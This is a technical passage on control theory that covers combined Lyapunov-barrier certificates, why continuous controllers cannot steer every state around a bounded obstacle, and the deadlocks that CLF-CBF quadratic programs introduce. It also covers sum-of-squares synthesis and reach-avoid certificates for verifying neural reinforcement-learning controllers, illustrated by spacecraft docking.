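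The states behind an obstacle in the plane show why. From some of them the plant passes the obstacle on the left, and from others on the right. If the starting state moves gradually from one that leads left to one that leads right, a continuous policy ensures that the trajectory over any fixed length of time also changes gradually. Somewhere in between, there must be a starting state from which the plant passes on neither side. It cannot go through the obstacle either, so it never reaches the origin.

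Suppose every safe state converges to the origin without touching the obstacle. Take a loop of starting states around the obstacle and let them all follow the closed-loop dynamics. They still form an unbroken loop at every later time. Because the origin is stable and the original loop is closed and bounded, there is one time T after which all of the states stay in a small disc around the origin that does not contain the obstacle. The loop has then slipped off the obstacle without crossing it, which is impossible in the plane, just as a rubber band on a table cannot come off a post without being lifted. In three dimensions a loop could slip over the obstacle, so the argument uses a sphere around it instead, and the same approach works in higher dimensions.

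If W existed, Sontag's formula would provide a continuous policy that brings every safe state to the origin, and we have just seen that no such policy exists. (For trajectories to be unique, the policy should be Lipschitz away from the origin. The strict decrease of W leaves enough room to replace the formula with a policy that is.)

The loop argument shows that the region of attraction of a stable equilibrium has no holes whenever trajectories depend continuously on where they start, regardless of the plant's equations, the strength of its motor or the certificate. Sontag's example of the dog and the cat illustrates this general fact. Keeping V and h separate does not avoid the problem. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, conclude that V and h cannot be strictly compatible either if the unsafe set has a bounded piece. Reis, Aguiar and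 Tabuada show that controllers that enforce both conditions by solving a quadratic program can also get stuck at unwanted equilibria.

### An obstacle on the diagonal

Braun and Kellett illustrate their theorem with a plant that is very easy to control. It has two state variables and two inputs, with x' = −x + u, so without any input the state moves straight to the origin. They take V = ‖x‖² and place an obstacle shaped like a rounded square around the point (2, 2). E is the square that extends one unit from this point in each direction along the axes. The nearest unsafe state is 1.83 units from the origin, as in the example at the start of this section.

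The formula for λ, with their value of ε, gives W a weight of 146,600 on the barrier term. (They take ε = 0.0001, but their h actually equals e⁻⁴, about 0.018, outside E. A weight just above 800 would have been enough, and the larger one is also valid.)

On the diagonal behind the obstacle, W rises with distance from the origin far out, because V does. Close to the obstacle, W rises towards it because of the hill. W therefore has a minimum along the diagonal, near (2.93, 2.93). This point is safe, since the unsafe set ends at about (2.71, 2.71). By symmetry, W also has no slope across the diagonal there, so its gradient is zero and no input can make W decrease.

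The point is a saddle, since W rises in both directions along the diagonal and falls to either side. A plant that starts exactly on the diagonal behind the obstacle reaches the saddle in finite time and cannot leave, because Sontag's formula moves it downhill along the diagonal from both sides at a speed no smaller than its distance from the origin. A plant that starts slightly off the diagonal goes around the obstacle.

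This failure may be acceptable in practice, because a randomly chosen starting state has probability zero of lying exactly on a line. Braun and Kellett point out that the original examples must have the same defect, but the geometry of those examples makes the critical trajectory harder to find. Fourteen simulated trajectories could easily miss it.

### An obstacle on the axis

In the second example, Braun and Kellett keep the plant and V but move the obstacle to (2, 0), so E is now the square with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. There is again a safe point behind the obstacle where the gradient of W is zero, near (2.97, 0), but this one is a local minimum. W rises in every direction from it, so the plant gets stuck there from a whole neighbourhood of starting states, not just from a line of them.

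The failing states include a wedge that extends to infinity, made up of every state with x₁ above 3 that lies within about 13 degrees of the x₁-axis as seen from the origin. Outside E the policy moves the state straight towards the origin, so a plant that starts in this wedge arrives behind the obstacle. W is then below its value at its saddles near (2.95, 0.90) and (2.95, −0.90), and a plant that arrives with W below that value can never get out.

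Whether the stuck point is a saddle or a minimum depends on the shape of the hill. As the state moves sideways from the stuck point, it gets farther from both the origin and the hill's centre, so V rises and the height of the hill falls. On the diagonal, the stuck point is a saddle because it lies behind a corner of the square, where the hill falls sharply to both sides. On the axis, it lies behind a flat side, where the hill hardly changes, so the rise in V is larger and the point is a minimum. A round hill always produces a saddle for this V, because its contours are more sharply curved than the circles around the origin. A better shape can therefore reduce the set of failing states to a line, but no shape can remove it.

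In both examples the plant stays safe even when it gets stuck and fails to converge. W never increases along the plant's trajectory, so a plant that starts outside the slightly enlarged unsafe set cannot enter it.

### Safe sets without holes

The most direct solution is to use W only when the safe set has no holes. This excludes a robot that must drive around a pillar, but it still covers many specifications, including the box in the double-integrator example and limits on the position and tilt of a cart-pole.

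Braun and Kellett's theorem requires the unsafe set to be unbounded, but this is not enough under the original definition. Mestres and Cortés point out that W also cannot exist if the safe set is unbounded. For example, the plant x' = −x in the plane, with the unsafe set x₁ > 1, is safe and stable from every state with x₁ ≤ 1. But the level set W ≤ 0 must be bounded, so there are safe states with W > 0 right next to unsafe ones far out along the line x₁ = 1, which violates the fourth condition. This problem comes from the definition, and it disappears if one claims safety only for states with W ≤ 0.

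Mestres and Cortés also give sufficient conditions for W to exist when the safe set is compact. These include the existence of a policy that strictly satisfies the barrier condition and a policy that stabilises the plant. Under these conditions, a single function can certify both safety and stability, as Romdlony and Jayawardhana intended.

Another option is to keep the obstacle but define W on fewer states. In *Smooth converse Lyapunov-barrier theorems for asymptotic stability with safety constraints*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2022) study the set of all states from which a closed loop with a fixed policy converges safely. They prove that this set is open and forward-invariant, and that a smooth Lyapunov function always exists on it. The function grows without limit towards the edge of the set, which keeps trajectories inside. It still works under small disturbances if the closed loop itself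 tolerates them.

With an obstacle on the diagonal, the set has to exclude both the obstacle and the half-line behind it. The set then has no hole, because the half-line connects the obstacle to infinity. The theorem is therefore consistent with the topological obstruction, but it no longer guarantees that every safe state converges.

The result is of limited use for finding a certificate. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not construct the function, and that writing down its domain would require knowing which states converge safely. Mestres and Cortés add that a controller based on such a function isn't well defined at the boundary of the safe set, because the function is infinite there.

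### Nonsmooth functions and policies that jump

If every state around an obstacle must converge, the policy has to be discontinuous, and the certificate has to allow for this. Braun and Kellett propose a "complete control Lyapunov function", which is Lipschitz continuous but may have kinks where an ordinary derivative does not exist. At each state, they use the one-sided rate at which the function changes as the plant starts to move in each possible direction.

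The merged function must be zero at the origin and grow without limit with distance from it. Each obstacle must have an open neighbourhood on whose edge the function is constant, and the function must be larger than that constant throughout the obstacle. At every state outside these neighbourhoods except the origin, some input must make the function decrease at a positive rate. The size of that input must stay within a bound that shrinks to zero at the origin. A policy that always picks such an input brings the plant to the origin, and the plant cannot enter a neighbourhood on the way.

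The simplest example is a robot in the plane that can move in any direction, x' = u, with a disc of radius 0.5 around (0, 2) as the obstacle. A natural attempt is

max{x₁² + x₂², 40 − 25(x₁² + (x₂ − 2)²)}

which puts a round peak over the disc. It fails at about (0, 3.10), behind the disc, where no direction of motion lowers it at a positive rate. (Braun and Kellett call this point a local minimum, but there are lower points arbitrarily close to it on either side. Their conclusion still holds.) They then replace the round peak with one whose contours are diamonds:

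max{x₁² + x₂², 40 − 25(|x₁| + |x₂ − 2|)}

Behind the disc, the peak now has a sharp ridge along the x₂-axis. From the ridge, the robot can descend to the left or right, and the function decreases at a positive rate either way. A policy that picks one side on the ridge and descends the nearer slope elsewhere takes the robot around the obstacle from every state. The function certifies all states outside a diamond slightly larger than the smallest one that contains the disc.

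The peak must also suit the plant. Braun and Kellett keep the obstacle but change the plant to x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + u and x₂' = −x₂ + u, which has only one input. On the upper left slope of the diamond, the input cancels out and the function's rate of change is 25(x₁ + 2x₂). This rate is positive close to the obstacle, so the function increases there whatever the controller does. Replacing |x₁| with 2|x₁| in the formula makes the diamond narrower. The input then no longer cancels out, and a sufficiently negative u makes the function decrease.

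This approach recovers the states that a continuous policy must lose, but it cannot use Sontag's explicit formula, so the controller has to search at each state for the input that lowers the function fastest. Braun and Kellett do not know whether every plant that can be steered safely to the origin has such a function, or a feedback policy that is robust to disturbances. Robustness matters because near the ridge a small measurement error can change which side the robot chooses. If the error changes sign at every reading, the robot may keep switching between left and right and make little progress.

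In *Complete control Lyapunov functions*, Braun, Kellett and Zaccarian (2019) extend the definition to a broader class of systems. They construct examples for linear plants and find even these difficult to construct. They prove weak stability, meaning that at least one trajectory from each state converges, but not necessarily all of them. In *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, Meng and Liu (2026) derive a nonsmooth W from a single partial differential equation.

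### Controllers with memory

A controller can also avoid the obstruction by storing its chosen direction in memory. A later chapter of Romdlony's thesis uses this idea for a different design, based on the plant's energy. He acknowledges that the function that guarantees safety may have several minima, so the plant can settle at the wrong one. He therefore uses a controller with at least two modes. One mode keeps the plant safe, and the other takes over near an unwanted equilibrium and steers the plant towards the right one.

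The loop argument does not apply to such a controller, because it can steer left in one mode and right in the other from the same plant state. Memory can also help with noise, since the controller need not choose a direction again at every reading. Braun and Kellett note that earlier controllers of this kind, which combined a local and a global policy, were robust to small measurement errors and disturbances. But the input now depends on the mode as well as the plant's state, so a proof has to cover every mode and show that the controller cannot switch back and forth forever without reaching the equilibrium.

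## Keeping two functions and enforcing both conditions

A third approach keeps V and h separate. At every instant, the controller solves a small optimization problem to find an input that meets both conditions. V and h do not depend on the policy, so they remain valid after retraining. One can also design V and h independently, but then the two conditions may conflict.

### The quadratic program

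Let π(x) be the input that the learned policy proposes. The controller chooses u and an extra number δ to minimize

½‖u − π(x)‖² + ½pδ²

subject to

∇V·f + ∇V·g u + c(V) ≤ δ

∇h·f + ∇h·g u + a(h) ≥ 0

where p is a positive weight. This is a quadratic program, because the cost is quadratic and both conditions are linear in u and δ. Standard software solves such programs fast enough to run inside a control loop. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, analyse a slightly more general form. Without the Lyapunov condition, the program is a safety filter, which changes the proposed input only as much as the barrier condition requires. With π = 0, it finds the smallest input that meets the barrier condition while trading off effort against δ.

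The number δ is called the slack. Without it, the two inequalities might have no common solution, leaving the controller with no input to apply. With it, any input satisfies the Lyapunov condition if δ is large enough, but the slack adds ½pδ² to the objective being minimized. The barrier condition has no slack, so safety is a hard constraint and stability a soft one. If h is a control barrier function, the program therefore always has a solution, and every solution satisfies the barrier condition, though V may rise. A larger p penalizes a rise in V more heavily, but no finite p rules it out. Mestres, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems through Control Barrier Functions*, acknowledge that a controller with a relaxed Lyapunov condition has no stability guarantee, although theirs performed well in examples.

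The safety proof also needs the resulting policy to be locally Lipschitz, which can fail at states where the input has no effect on h. Tan and Dimarogonas prove in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that the policy is locally Lipschitz if there are no such states. If π itself satisfies the Lyapunov condition, such states are allowed as long as the barrier condition holds strictly at them.

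### What a barrier filter does to a convergent policy

Suppose a proof shows that V decreases under π, and we then add a safety filter. Let m = ∇h·(f + gπ) + a(h) be the margin by which π meets the barrier condition. If m ≥ 0, the filter leaves π unchanged. If m < 0, it applies

u = π − m(∇h·g)ᵀ/‖∇h·g‖²

The correction adds −m(∇V·g)(∇h·g)ᵀ/‖∇h·g‖² to V'. Since −m is positive, this term raises V' wherever the inputs that increase h also tend to increase V. The original convergence proof does not cover those states.

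In a simple example, the plant is x' = u in the plane, the goal is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centered at (2, 0). The policy is π = −x, with V = ½‖x‖², h = ‖x − (2, 0)‖² − 1 and a(h) = 2h. Then m = 6 − 4x₁, so the filter intervenes exactly where x₁ > 1.5. At (3, 0), on the edge of the obstacle opposite the goal, the policy outputs (−3, 0), but the barrier condition requires u₁ ≥ 0. The closest permitted input is zero, so the plant stops there.

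In this example, almost all safe trajectories still converge to the origin. A direct calculation shows that V decreases at every safe state except the origin and (3, 0), so every safe trajectory converges to one of these two points. Only those that start on the half-line behind the obstacle end at (3, 0). A plant that starts slightly to one side of the half-line goes around the obstacle and converges to the origin.

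A second policy, π = −(x₁, 6x₂), also brings every state to the origin when there is no filter. The filtered plant again has an equilibrium at (3, 0), but this one attracts nearby states. Close to it, the filter adds about 3x₂ to the sideways velocity, so x₂' ≈ −3x₂, whereas the first policy gave x₂' ≈ 2x₂. Every state on the obstacle's edge within about 66 degrees of (3, 0), measured from the obstacle's centre, slides towards that point. The convergence proofs for the two unfiltered policies do not show this difference.

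### Why the Lyapunov condition does not free the plant

Adding the Lyapunov condition to the program does not help at (3, 0). Take π = 0 and c(V) = V. At this state V = 4.5, ∇V = (3, 0), h = 0 and ∇h = (2, 0), so the two conditions become

3u₁ + 4.5 ≤ δ and 2u₁ ≥ 0

Without slack, the Lyapunov condition would require u₁ ≤ −1.5, while the barrier condition requires u₁ ≥ 0. A positive u₁ would increase both the effort and the slack, so the program returns u = 0 and δ = 4.5, and the plant stops. The result is the same with π = −x.

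The weight p does not affect this result. Tan and Dimarogonas prove more generally, for the program with π = 0, that changing p cannot remove an equilibrium on the boundary if ∇V and ∇h point in the same direction there and the plant's own motion f does not increase h. They simulate x' = −x + u with an obstacle of radius 2 around (0, 4). For every p they tried, one trajectory stopped at (0, 6) and all others reached the origin.

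### When unwanted equilibria attract nearby states

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) show in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that, for x' = u, an unwanted equilibrium on the boundary can occur only where ∇V and ∇h are parallel. They also show that if ∇V = k∇h at the equilibrium, it is asymptotically stable, and so attracts nearby states, when H_V − kH_h is positive definite. Here H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h.

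The test is stricter than necessary, and their own example fails it. They use V = 3x₁² + ½x₂² and an obstacle of radius 1.5 around (0, 3). The equilibrium is at (0, 4.5), on the far side of the obstacle. There, H_V − kH_h has diagonal entries 3 and −2, so it is not positive definite, yet the equilibrium attracts. Only the entry 3, for motion along the edge, matters, because the barrier condition determines the motion perpendicular to the edge and brings the state to the edge. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar confirm this for a broader class of plants, showing that the linearized closed loop always has the negative eigenvalue −a'(0) in the direction of ∇h.

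In the plane, the corrected test means that an unwanted equilibrium attracts if V, measured only along the obstacle's edge, has a minimum with positive curvature at that point. In the simulations of Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, even a trajectory that started at (4, 4), about 2.6 units from the obstacle, did not reach the origin.

The slack can also stop the plant far from any obstacle. Tan and Dimarogonas consider the plant x' = x + u, which moves away from the origin without control, and set π = 0, V = ½‖x‖² and c(V) = V. Near the origin, accepting some slack adds less to the program's objective than applying a large enough input. The plant comes to rest at a distance of √(2/p) from the origin, and the origin repels nearby states. Increasing p from 1 to 100 reduces this distance from 1.41 to 0.14, but no finite p makes it zero. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria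 in the Quadratic Program Framework*, write that the program guarantees local stability of the minimum of V, but this example is an exception.

With several barriers, the program may have no solution, because none of the barrier conditions has slack. For plants that stand still without input, u = 0 satisfies all the barrier conditions inside the safe set. For other plants, Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar give a sufficient condition for a solution to exist.

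They also prove that in n dimensions, an equilibrium is always stable if n barrier boundaries with independent gradients meet there. For example, replace the obstacle with two overlapping discs of radius 1 centred at (2, 0.8) and (2, −0.8). Their edges cross at (2.6, 0), forming a notch on the side away from the origin. With x' = u and π = −x, the input closest to π that satisfies both barrier conditions at this point is u = 0. The plant gets stuck there from every starting point in a neighbourhood, whereas the same policy gets stuck behind a single disc only when it starts on a half-line. Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility and deadlock among the open problems for reinforcement learning with barrier filters.

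### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to choose π so that it already satisfies the Lyapunov condition. Tan and Dimarogonas prove that, under their Lipschitz conditions, the program then has no equilibrium inside the safe set except the origin, and the origin is locally asymptotically stable. Wherever π also satisfies the barrier condition, the program applies π unchanged, with no slack. Their π can come from Sontag's formula, but a learned policy would first need a proof that it satisfies the Lyapunov condition at every state.

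For the system x' = x + u and the obstacle around (0, 4), they choose π = −2x and estimate that every safe state within 3.3 of the origin converges. An ordinary level set inside the safe region could extend only 2 units, the distance to the obstacle. They report that the method in *Optimization-Based Safe Stabilizing Feedback with Guaranteed Region of Attraction* (Mestres and Cortés, 2022) also gives a radius of 2. However, the equilibrium at (0, 6) remains, and the theorem does not rule out trajectories that circle forever.

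The remedy can work from every state if the safe set has no hole. In an example by Tan and Dimarogonas, the plant has position x₁ and velocity x₂, with x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = x₁ + u, and the safe set is an ellipse around the origin. With π = 0 and p = 1, the plant can come to rest 2.73 units from the goal, and with p = 10 it can still stop 0.86 units away. With π = −2x₁ − x₂, they verify that the plant reaches the goal from every state, for any p.

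Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada instead rotate V as the plant moves. They use a V whose level sets are not round and let the program choose how fast V rotates, along with u. An extra condition keeps ∇V and ∇h from becoming parallel near the obstacle. If the program has a solution, no equilibrium remains on the boundary. The theorem assumes that h is convex and that there are enough inputs to move the state in every direction. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that it also assumes, without proof, that the program has a solution.

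If the controller varies continuously, rotation also cannot bring every safe state to the goal around a bounded obstacle. V starts with the same orientation for every trajectory, so the loop argument from the previous section still applies. At least one safe state must fail to converge, even if its trajectory never comes to rest on the edge.

A more modest aim is to make the unwanted equilibria unstable rather than remove them. Reis and Aguiar derive conditions for this when V and h are quadratic and the plant is either linear or has no motion of its own and can move in every direction. Their controller smoothly changes the shape of V in certain regions of the state space. For example, with the obstacle around (2, 0) and V = ½(x₁² + ax₂²), the point (3, 0) attracts when a = 6 but not when a < 3. They also describe escaping some deadlocks by perturbing the constraints, but this can let the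 plant leave the safe set if the deadlock is on the boundary.

### Strict compatibility

All these remedies deal with a conflict between V and h after it has arisen. The conflict doesn't arise if the pair is strictly compatible, as Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) define the term in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*. Let C be the set where h ≥ 0. It must be closed and bounded and contain the origin in its interior. There are two further conditions:

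- At every state of an open region containing C, except the origin, some input gives V' < 0.
- At every boundary state of C, a single input gives both V' < 0 and h' > 0.

At (3, 0) in the obstacle example, ∇V = 1.5∇h, so V' = 1.5h' for every input. No input can make V decrease while h increases, so the pair is not strictly compatible.

As we saw in the previous section, no pair is strictly compatible around a bounded obstacle. This follows easily when V is a control Lyapunov function on the whole space. Its gradient is then nonzero everywhere except at the origin, so V reaches its maximum over the obstacle at a point on the edge. At that point ∇V and ∇h both point straight out of the obstacle, so V' is a positive multiple of h' for any plant.

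The two conditions are more likely to be compatible when the safe set has no holes. If x' = u and C is convex with the origin in its interior, then u = −x lowers V = ½‖x‖² and points strictly into C from every boundary state. More complex plants require a proof that the conditions are compatible.

Quartz and colleagues show how to turn a strictly compatible pair into a safe and stabilizing policy. At each state away from the origin, some input satisfies the required inequalities. Because the inequalities are strict and the functions are continuous, the same input also works at all nearby states. The policy takes a weighted average of the inputs that work at each state, with weights that vary smoothly between states. This average also satisfies the inequalities because they are linear in u. Near the origin, the policy switches to a stabilizing controller, which exists under an extra assumption,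 for example that arbitrarily small inputs are enough to make V decrease there.

We can then drop the slack from the quadratic program. The blended policy increases h on the boundary and, by continuity, in a thin layer inside it. Deeper inside C, h is at least some positive number, so the barrier condition with a(h) = κh permits the blended policy if κ is large enough. A small enough function c makes the Lyapunov condition hold for the same policy. The program without slack therefore has a solution at every state of C, so stability becomes a hard constraint too. The learned policy can supply any input, and the program corrects it when necessary. The proof still requires the corrected policy to be regular enough for trajectories to exist.

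Quartz and colleagues apply the joint condition only at the boundary, whereas Mestres and Cortés call V and h compatible only if the conditions have a common solution at every state of C. Quartz and colleagues expect their weaker requirement to make computed certificates less conservative. They also prove that a strictly compatible pair exists exactly when a suitable single function does. Their definition places no limit on the size of the input.

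Keeping two functions can also help when V is not a control Lyapunov function everywhere. Mestres and colleagues treat the states where V can decrease as the safe set and use a barrier function to keep the plant there. In one of their examples, V = ½‖x‖² cannot decrease if x₂ = 0 and x₁ is at least 2.02, because the input has no effect on V there. The barrier function h = 2 − x₁ − x₂ keeps the plant away from those states, and the two functions are compatible on the remaining set.

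### Computing compatible pairs with sums of squares

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions*, compute compatible pairs for plants described by polynomials. Their method uses the fact that a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials. Convex optimization can search for such a sum, and finding one proves an inequality at every state.

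Earlier methods searched for V and h together with a polynomial controller, and could fail if only a more complicated controller would work. Dai and colleagues require only that at every state where V ≤ 1 and h ≥ 0, some input within the plant's limits satisfies both conditions. They use Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, to restate this requirement without the input. Their test is exact in principle, but in practice they limit the degree of the polynomials, so a successful search proves that V and h are compatible, while a failed search is inconclusive.

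The method finds V and h by alternating between two steps. The first holds V and h fixed and finds auxiliary polynomials that prove they are compatible. The second holds most of these polynomials fixed and changes V and h to cover more states from a chosen list. The search starts from a small compatible region, with h = 1 − V. Each step preserves compatibility, so V and h are a valid pair even if the search stops early.

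The first test system has an angle θ and a second variable γ, with

θ' = u and γ' = −sin θ − u

and the input limit −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. States with sin θ + cos θ + γ + 1 ≤ 0 are unsafe. To make the system polynomial, they use sin θ and cos θ as separate variables, linked by sin² θ + cos² θ = 1. With quadratic V and h, the first step took 0.05 seconds and the second 0.08. The compatible region grew from a small ellipse until it almost touched both the unsafe states and the states where the two conditions conflict.

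For comparison, V and h were also designed separately, using an earlier method from *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (Dai and Permenter, 2022). This time h described the safe region exactly. Some states with V ≤ 1 and h ≥ 0 then had no admissible input that satisfied both conditions, so a quadratic program without slack would fail there. An exact h leaves the controller little choice of input near the edge of the safe region. At θ = 0.1 on the edge, for example, the barrier condition permits only inputs between −1 and about −0.95, whatever the Lyapunov condition requires.

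The second system is a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables and four rotor thrusts, which has to reach a goal without hitting the ground 0.5 metres below it. V and h are again quadratic, and the two steps took 213 and 149 seconds. The quadratic program minimized thrust, so the quadrotor first sank towards the ground. The barrier condition then stopped its descent, and it rose to the goal. In the simulations, V converged to zero and h stayed positive, as the sum-of-squares certificate guarantees for the whole region.

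The main limitation is that safe sets with complicated shapes are hard to represent. Dai and colleagues note that a single polynomial h needs a very high degree to describe such a set, which makes the optimization large and numerically unreliable. They propose taking the minimum of several simpler barrier functions instead.

Several later papers use compatible pairs to build a single certificate. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) merges strictly compatible pairs either by using a smooth approximation of the maximum or by joining them smoothly. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) extends the verification to bounded inputs, but leaves scaling to higher-dimensional plants for future work. *Construction of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions from CLF-CBF Pairs* (2026) gives examples where a policy based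 on V alone violates the safety constraint but one based on the merged function satisfies it.

Other recent work keeps the pair and replaces the quadratic program. *Construction of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions from CLF-CBF Pairs* describes explicit formulas for single-input plants and a method that produces a smooth policy for any number of linear conditions, provided that some input satisfies them all strictly. A neural network can approximate that policy, but the approximation needs its own proof that it satisfies the conditions.

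## Reaching a goal region instead of an exact equilibrium

All the proofs so far need an exact equilibrium, but a trained policy rarely has one at the specified point. The origin is an equilibrium only if π(0) is an input that holds the plant still there. Training rewards a network for bringing the plant close to the target, but it does not force π(0) to equal such an input.

For example, suppose a closed loop with one state variable follows x⁺ = x/2 + 0.01, where the 0.01 comes from a small error in the policy's output. The plant settles at 0.02 instead of 0. No Lyapunov function can prove that the origin is stable, because V is zero at 0 and increases when the state moves from there to 0.01. In practice, an error of 0.02 may not matter.

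Researchers verifying deep reinforcement learning, which uses networks with several layers, therefore often choose an easier task, called reach-while-avoid. The policy must bring the plant into a goal region around the target and avoid a set of unsafe states on the way. This also removes the need to check states very close to the target, where V decreases too little for a computer to confirm easily.

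### The certificate and its proof

The specification consists of a set of initial states, a goal region and an unsafe set that overlaps neither of them. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a function V and three numbers α, β and ε, with α > β and ε > 0. There are three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β at every initial state.
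- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal region where V(x) ≤ β.

V must also have a lower bound c, which a continuous network always has on a closed and bounded region. V does not have to be zero at the target, or even continuous.

Safety follows because V is at most β in every initial state and every step lowers V until the plant reaches the goal region. V therefore stays at or below β during that time, so the trajectory cannot enter an unsafe state, where V ≥ α > β.

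If the first k states of the trajectory all lie outside the goal region, then V is at most β − kε after k steps. V is never less than c, so k is at most (β − c)/ε, and the plant reaches the goal region within that many steps. With β = 1, c = 0 and ε = 0.02, this is 50 steps.

The closed loop x⁺ = x/2 + 0.01 has these numbers if V = |x|, the initial states are |x| ≤ 1, the goal region is |x| ≤ 0.06 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 2. The state actually reaches the goal region within five steps. The bound is ten times larger because it assumes the smallest drop in V at every step, and V drops much faster far from the goal region.

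The third condition must hold at every state the plant can visit before it reaches the goal region. If the check covers only a box, treating everything outside the box as unsafe excludes jumps that leave it.

### What happens after arrival

The certificate's guarantees end once the plant reaches the goal region. Suppose the state follows x⁺ = x − 1. Let the initial states run from 2 to 5, let the goal region run from −0.5 to 1, and let every state x ≤ −1 be unsafe. Take V = x for positive x and V = −10x otherwise. All three conditions hold with β = 5, α = 10 and ε = 1. The plant reaches the goal region within five steps, but two steps after reaching it, the plant is in the unsafe set.

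A stronger specification, called reach-avoid-stay, rules this out. Meng and colleagues require that there be a time T after which every trajectory from the initial set stays in the target set, and that none of these trajectories ever enter the unsafe set. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) introduces Fossil 2.0, a software tool that searches for neural certificates of both kinds. In *Fossil 2.0* (2023), the set where the plant must eventually stay can differ from the one it must first reach.

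A plant that stays in the goal region may circle there forever instead of converging to a point. Meng and colleagues therefore obtain only a weaker counterpart of their theorem on safe convergence. If the plant meets a reach-avoid-stay specification under every disturbance up to some size, a Lyapunov-barrier function exists for any smaller size. *Lyapunov-Barrier Characterization of Robust Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications for Hybrid Systems* (2022) extends this theory to systems that combine continuous motion with jumps.

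A local Lyapunov function can prove that the plant stays in the goal region and converges to an equilibrium there. Let U be such a function, with a level set Ω that lies inside the goal region and on which U decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium. If we use Ω as the goal of the reach-avoid certificate, the certificate proves that the plant reaches Ω, and the level-set theorem proves that it stays there and converges. Together, Ω and the states outside it with V ≤ β form a forward-invariant safe set, so the two proofs establish the full joint specification.

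In the example with x⁺ = x/2 + 0.01, the function U = |x − 0.02| halves at every step. Its level set U ≤ 0.04 runs from −0.02 to 0.06, which is inside the goal region. V = |x| still drops by at least 0.02 at each step outside this smaller set, so the two functions together prove convergence to 0.02. However, we had to know the true equilibrium to find U.

Even if Ω lies inside the goal region, a certificate that only proves the plant reaches that region is not enough, because the plant could enter it at a point outside Ω and leave again.

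### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues test their method on a published benchmark in which one spacecraft must dock with another. The motion is in a plane, so the state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg, and its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton along each axis. Its speed must not exceed

0.2 + 0.002054d metres per second

where d is the distance to the other craft in metres. Full thrust along one axis, starting from rest, would break this limit in about two and a half seconds.

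The benchmark counts the spacecraft as docked when it is within 0.5 metres of the other craft. For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues replace the circle of that radius with a square that fits inside it, with sides of 0.7 metres, because linear inequalities can describe a square. The spacecraft starts at rest in a larger square, which extends *a* metres from the other craft in each direction along both axes. States are unsafe if they break the speed limit or lie more than *a* + 1 metres away along either axis. The safe set has no holes, so the topological obstruction from bounded obstacles does not arise.

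Before attempting any proof, they trained networks of seven sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each from 4,000 random starting positions up to 10 metres away along each axis. Six of the seven docked in at least 99% of runs, but safety varied widely, and larger networks were not reliably safer. A network with two layers of 32 neurons docked in every run but was safe in only 5% of them. One with two layers of 64 was safe in every run, and one with two layers of 200 was safe in 92%.

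A direct proof would have to follow the policy for the whole approach, which took 50 steps or more on average. This would require checking 50 linked copies of the network, which Mandal and colleagues consider too much for current verification programs. They describe two other methods that failed in the extended version of their paper. The first looked for a property, such as decreasing distance, that holds over every short run of steps. It failed mostly when the spacecraft was close to the target along one axis and needed a more complicated manoeuvre. The second divided the state space into cells and recorded which cells could lead to which. Near the docking region, where the spacecraft moves slowly, this produced loops between cells even when the real trajectories docked.

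They also simplified the policy to make it easier to verify. Its two hidden layers have 20 neurons each instead of the benchmark's 256, and its activation functions are piecewise linear. They removed two nonlinear observations from the policy's input and based the distance reward on the sum of the distances along the two axes. The proof therefore does not cover the benchmark's original policy.

### Filtering the certificate

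The certificate V is a second network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. Mandal and colleagues train the policy and V together, then use the verification program Marabou to search for violations. They add any violations to the training data and repeat the process until none remain.

The first improvement, called filtering, fixes the value of V wherever the specification already determines it. A simple test identifies goal and unsafe states, and filtering sets V to −10 on goal states and 1.2 on unsafe states. The network supplies V everywhere else. With β = 1 and α = 1.00001, the condition on unsafe states then holds automatically and needs no check.

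Filtering also helps with the last step before arrival. A newly initialised network may give high values to some goal states, so a step into the goal region could raise V and violate the decrease condition even though the spacecraft has reached its goal. Filtering sets V = −10 throughout the goal region, which makes the condition easy to satisfy on such steps. The check can also accept any step into the goal region without evaluating V, which adds at most one step to the bound on the arrival time. The fixed values make V jump at the edges of the goal region and the unsafe set, which the proof allows.

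### Composing several certificates

Filtering alone worked only for small starting squares, so Mandal and colleagues also divide the spacecraft's approach into stages, each with its own policy and certificate. The innermost stage brings the spacecraft from a small square to the docking region. The next stage starts from a larger square, and its goal is to reach the states from which the inner certificate already guarantees docking. These are the states outside the inner unsafe set where the inner V is at most β. They can add further stages in the same way.

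A simple controller starts with the innermost stage whose starting square contains the spacecraft and switches to the next stage inwards whenever the spacecraft reaches the current goal. The spacecraft is usually moving at the switch, although every initial state is at rest. The next stage's proof still applies because it covers any state with V ≤ β. The controller needs memory to keep track of its current stage. It only switches inwards, so it cannot switch back and forth, and the total number of steps is at most the sum of the bounds for the stages.

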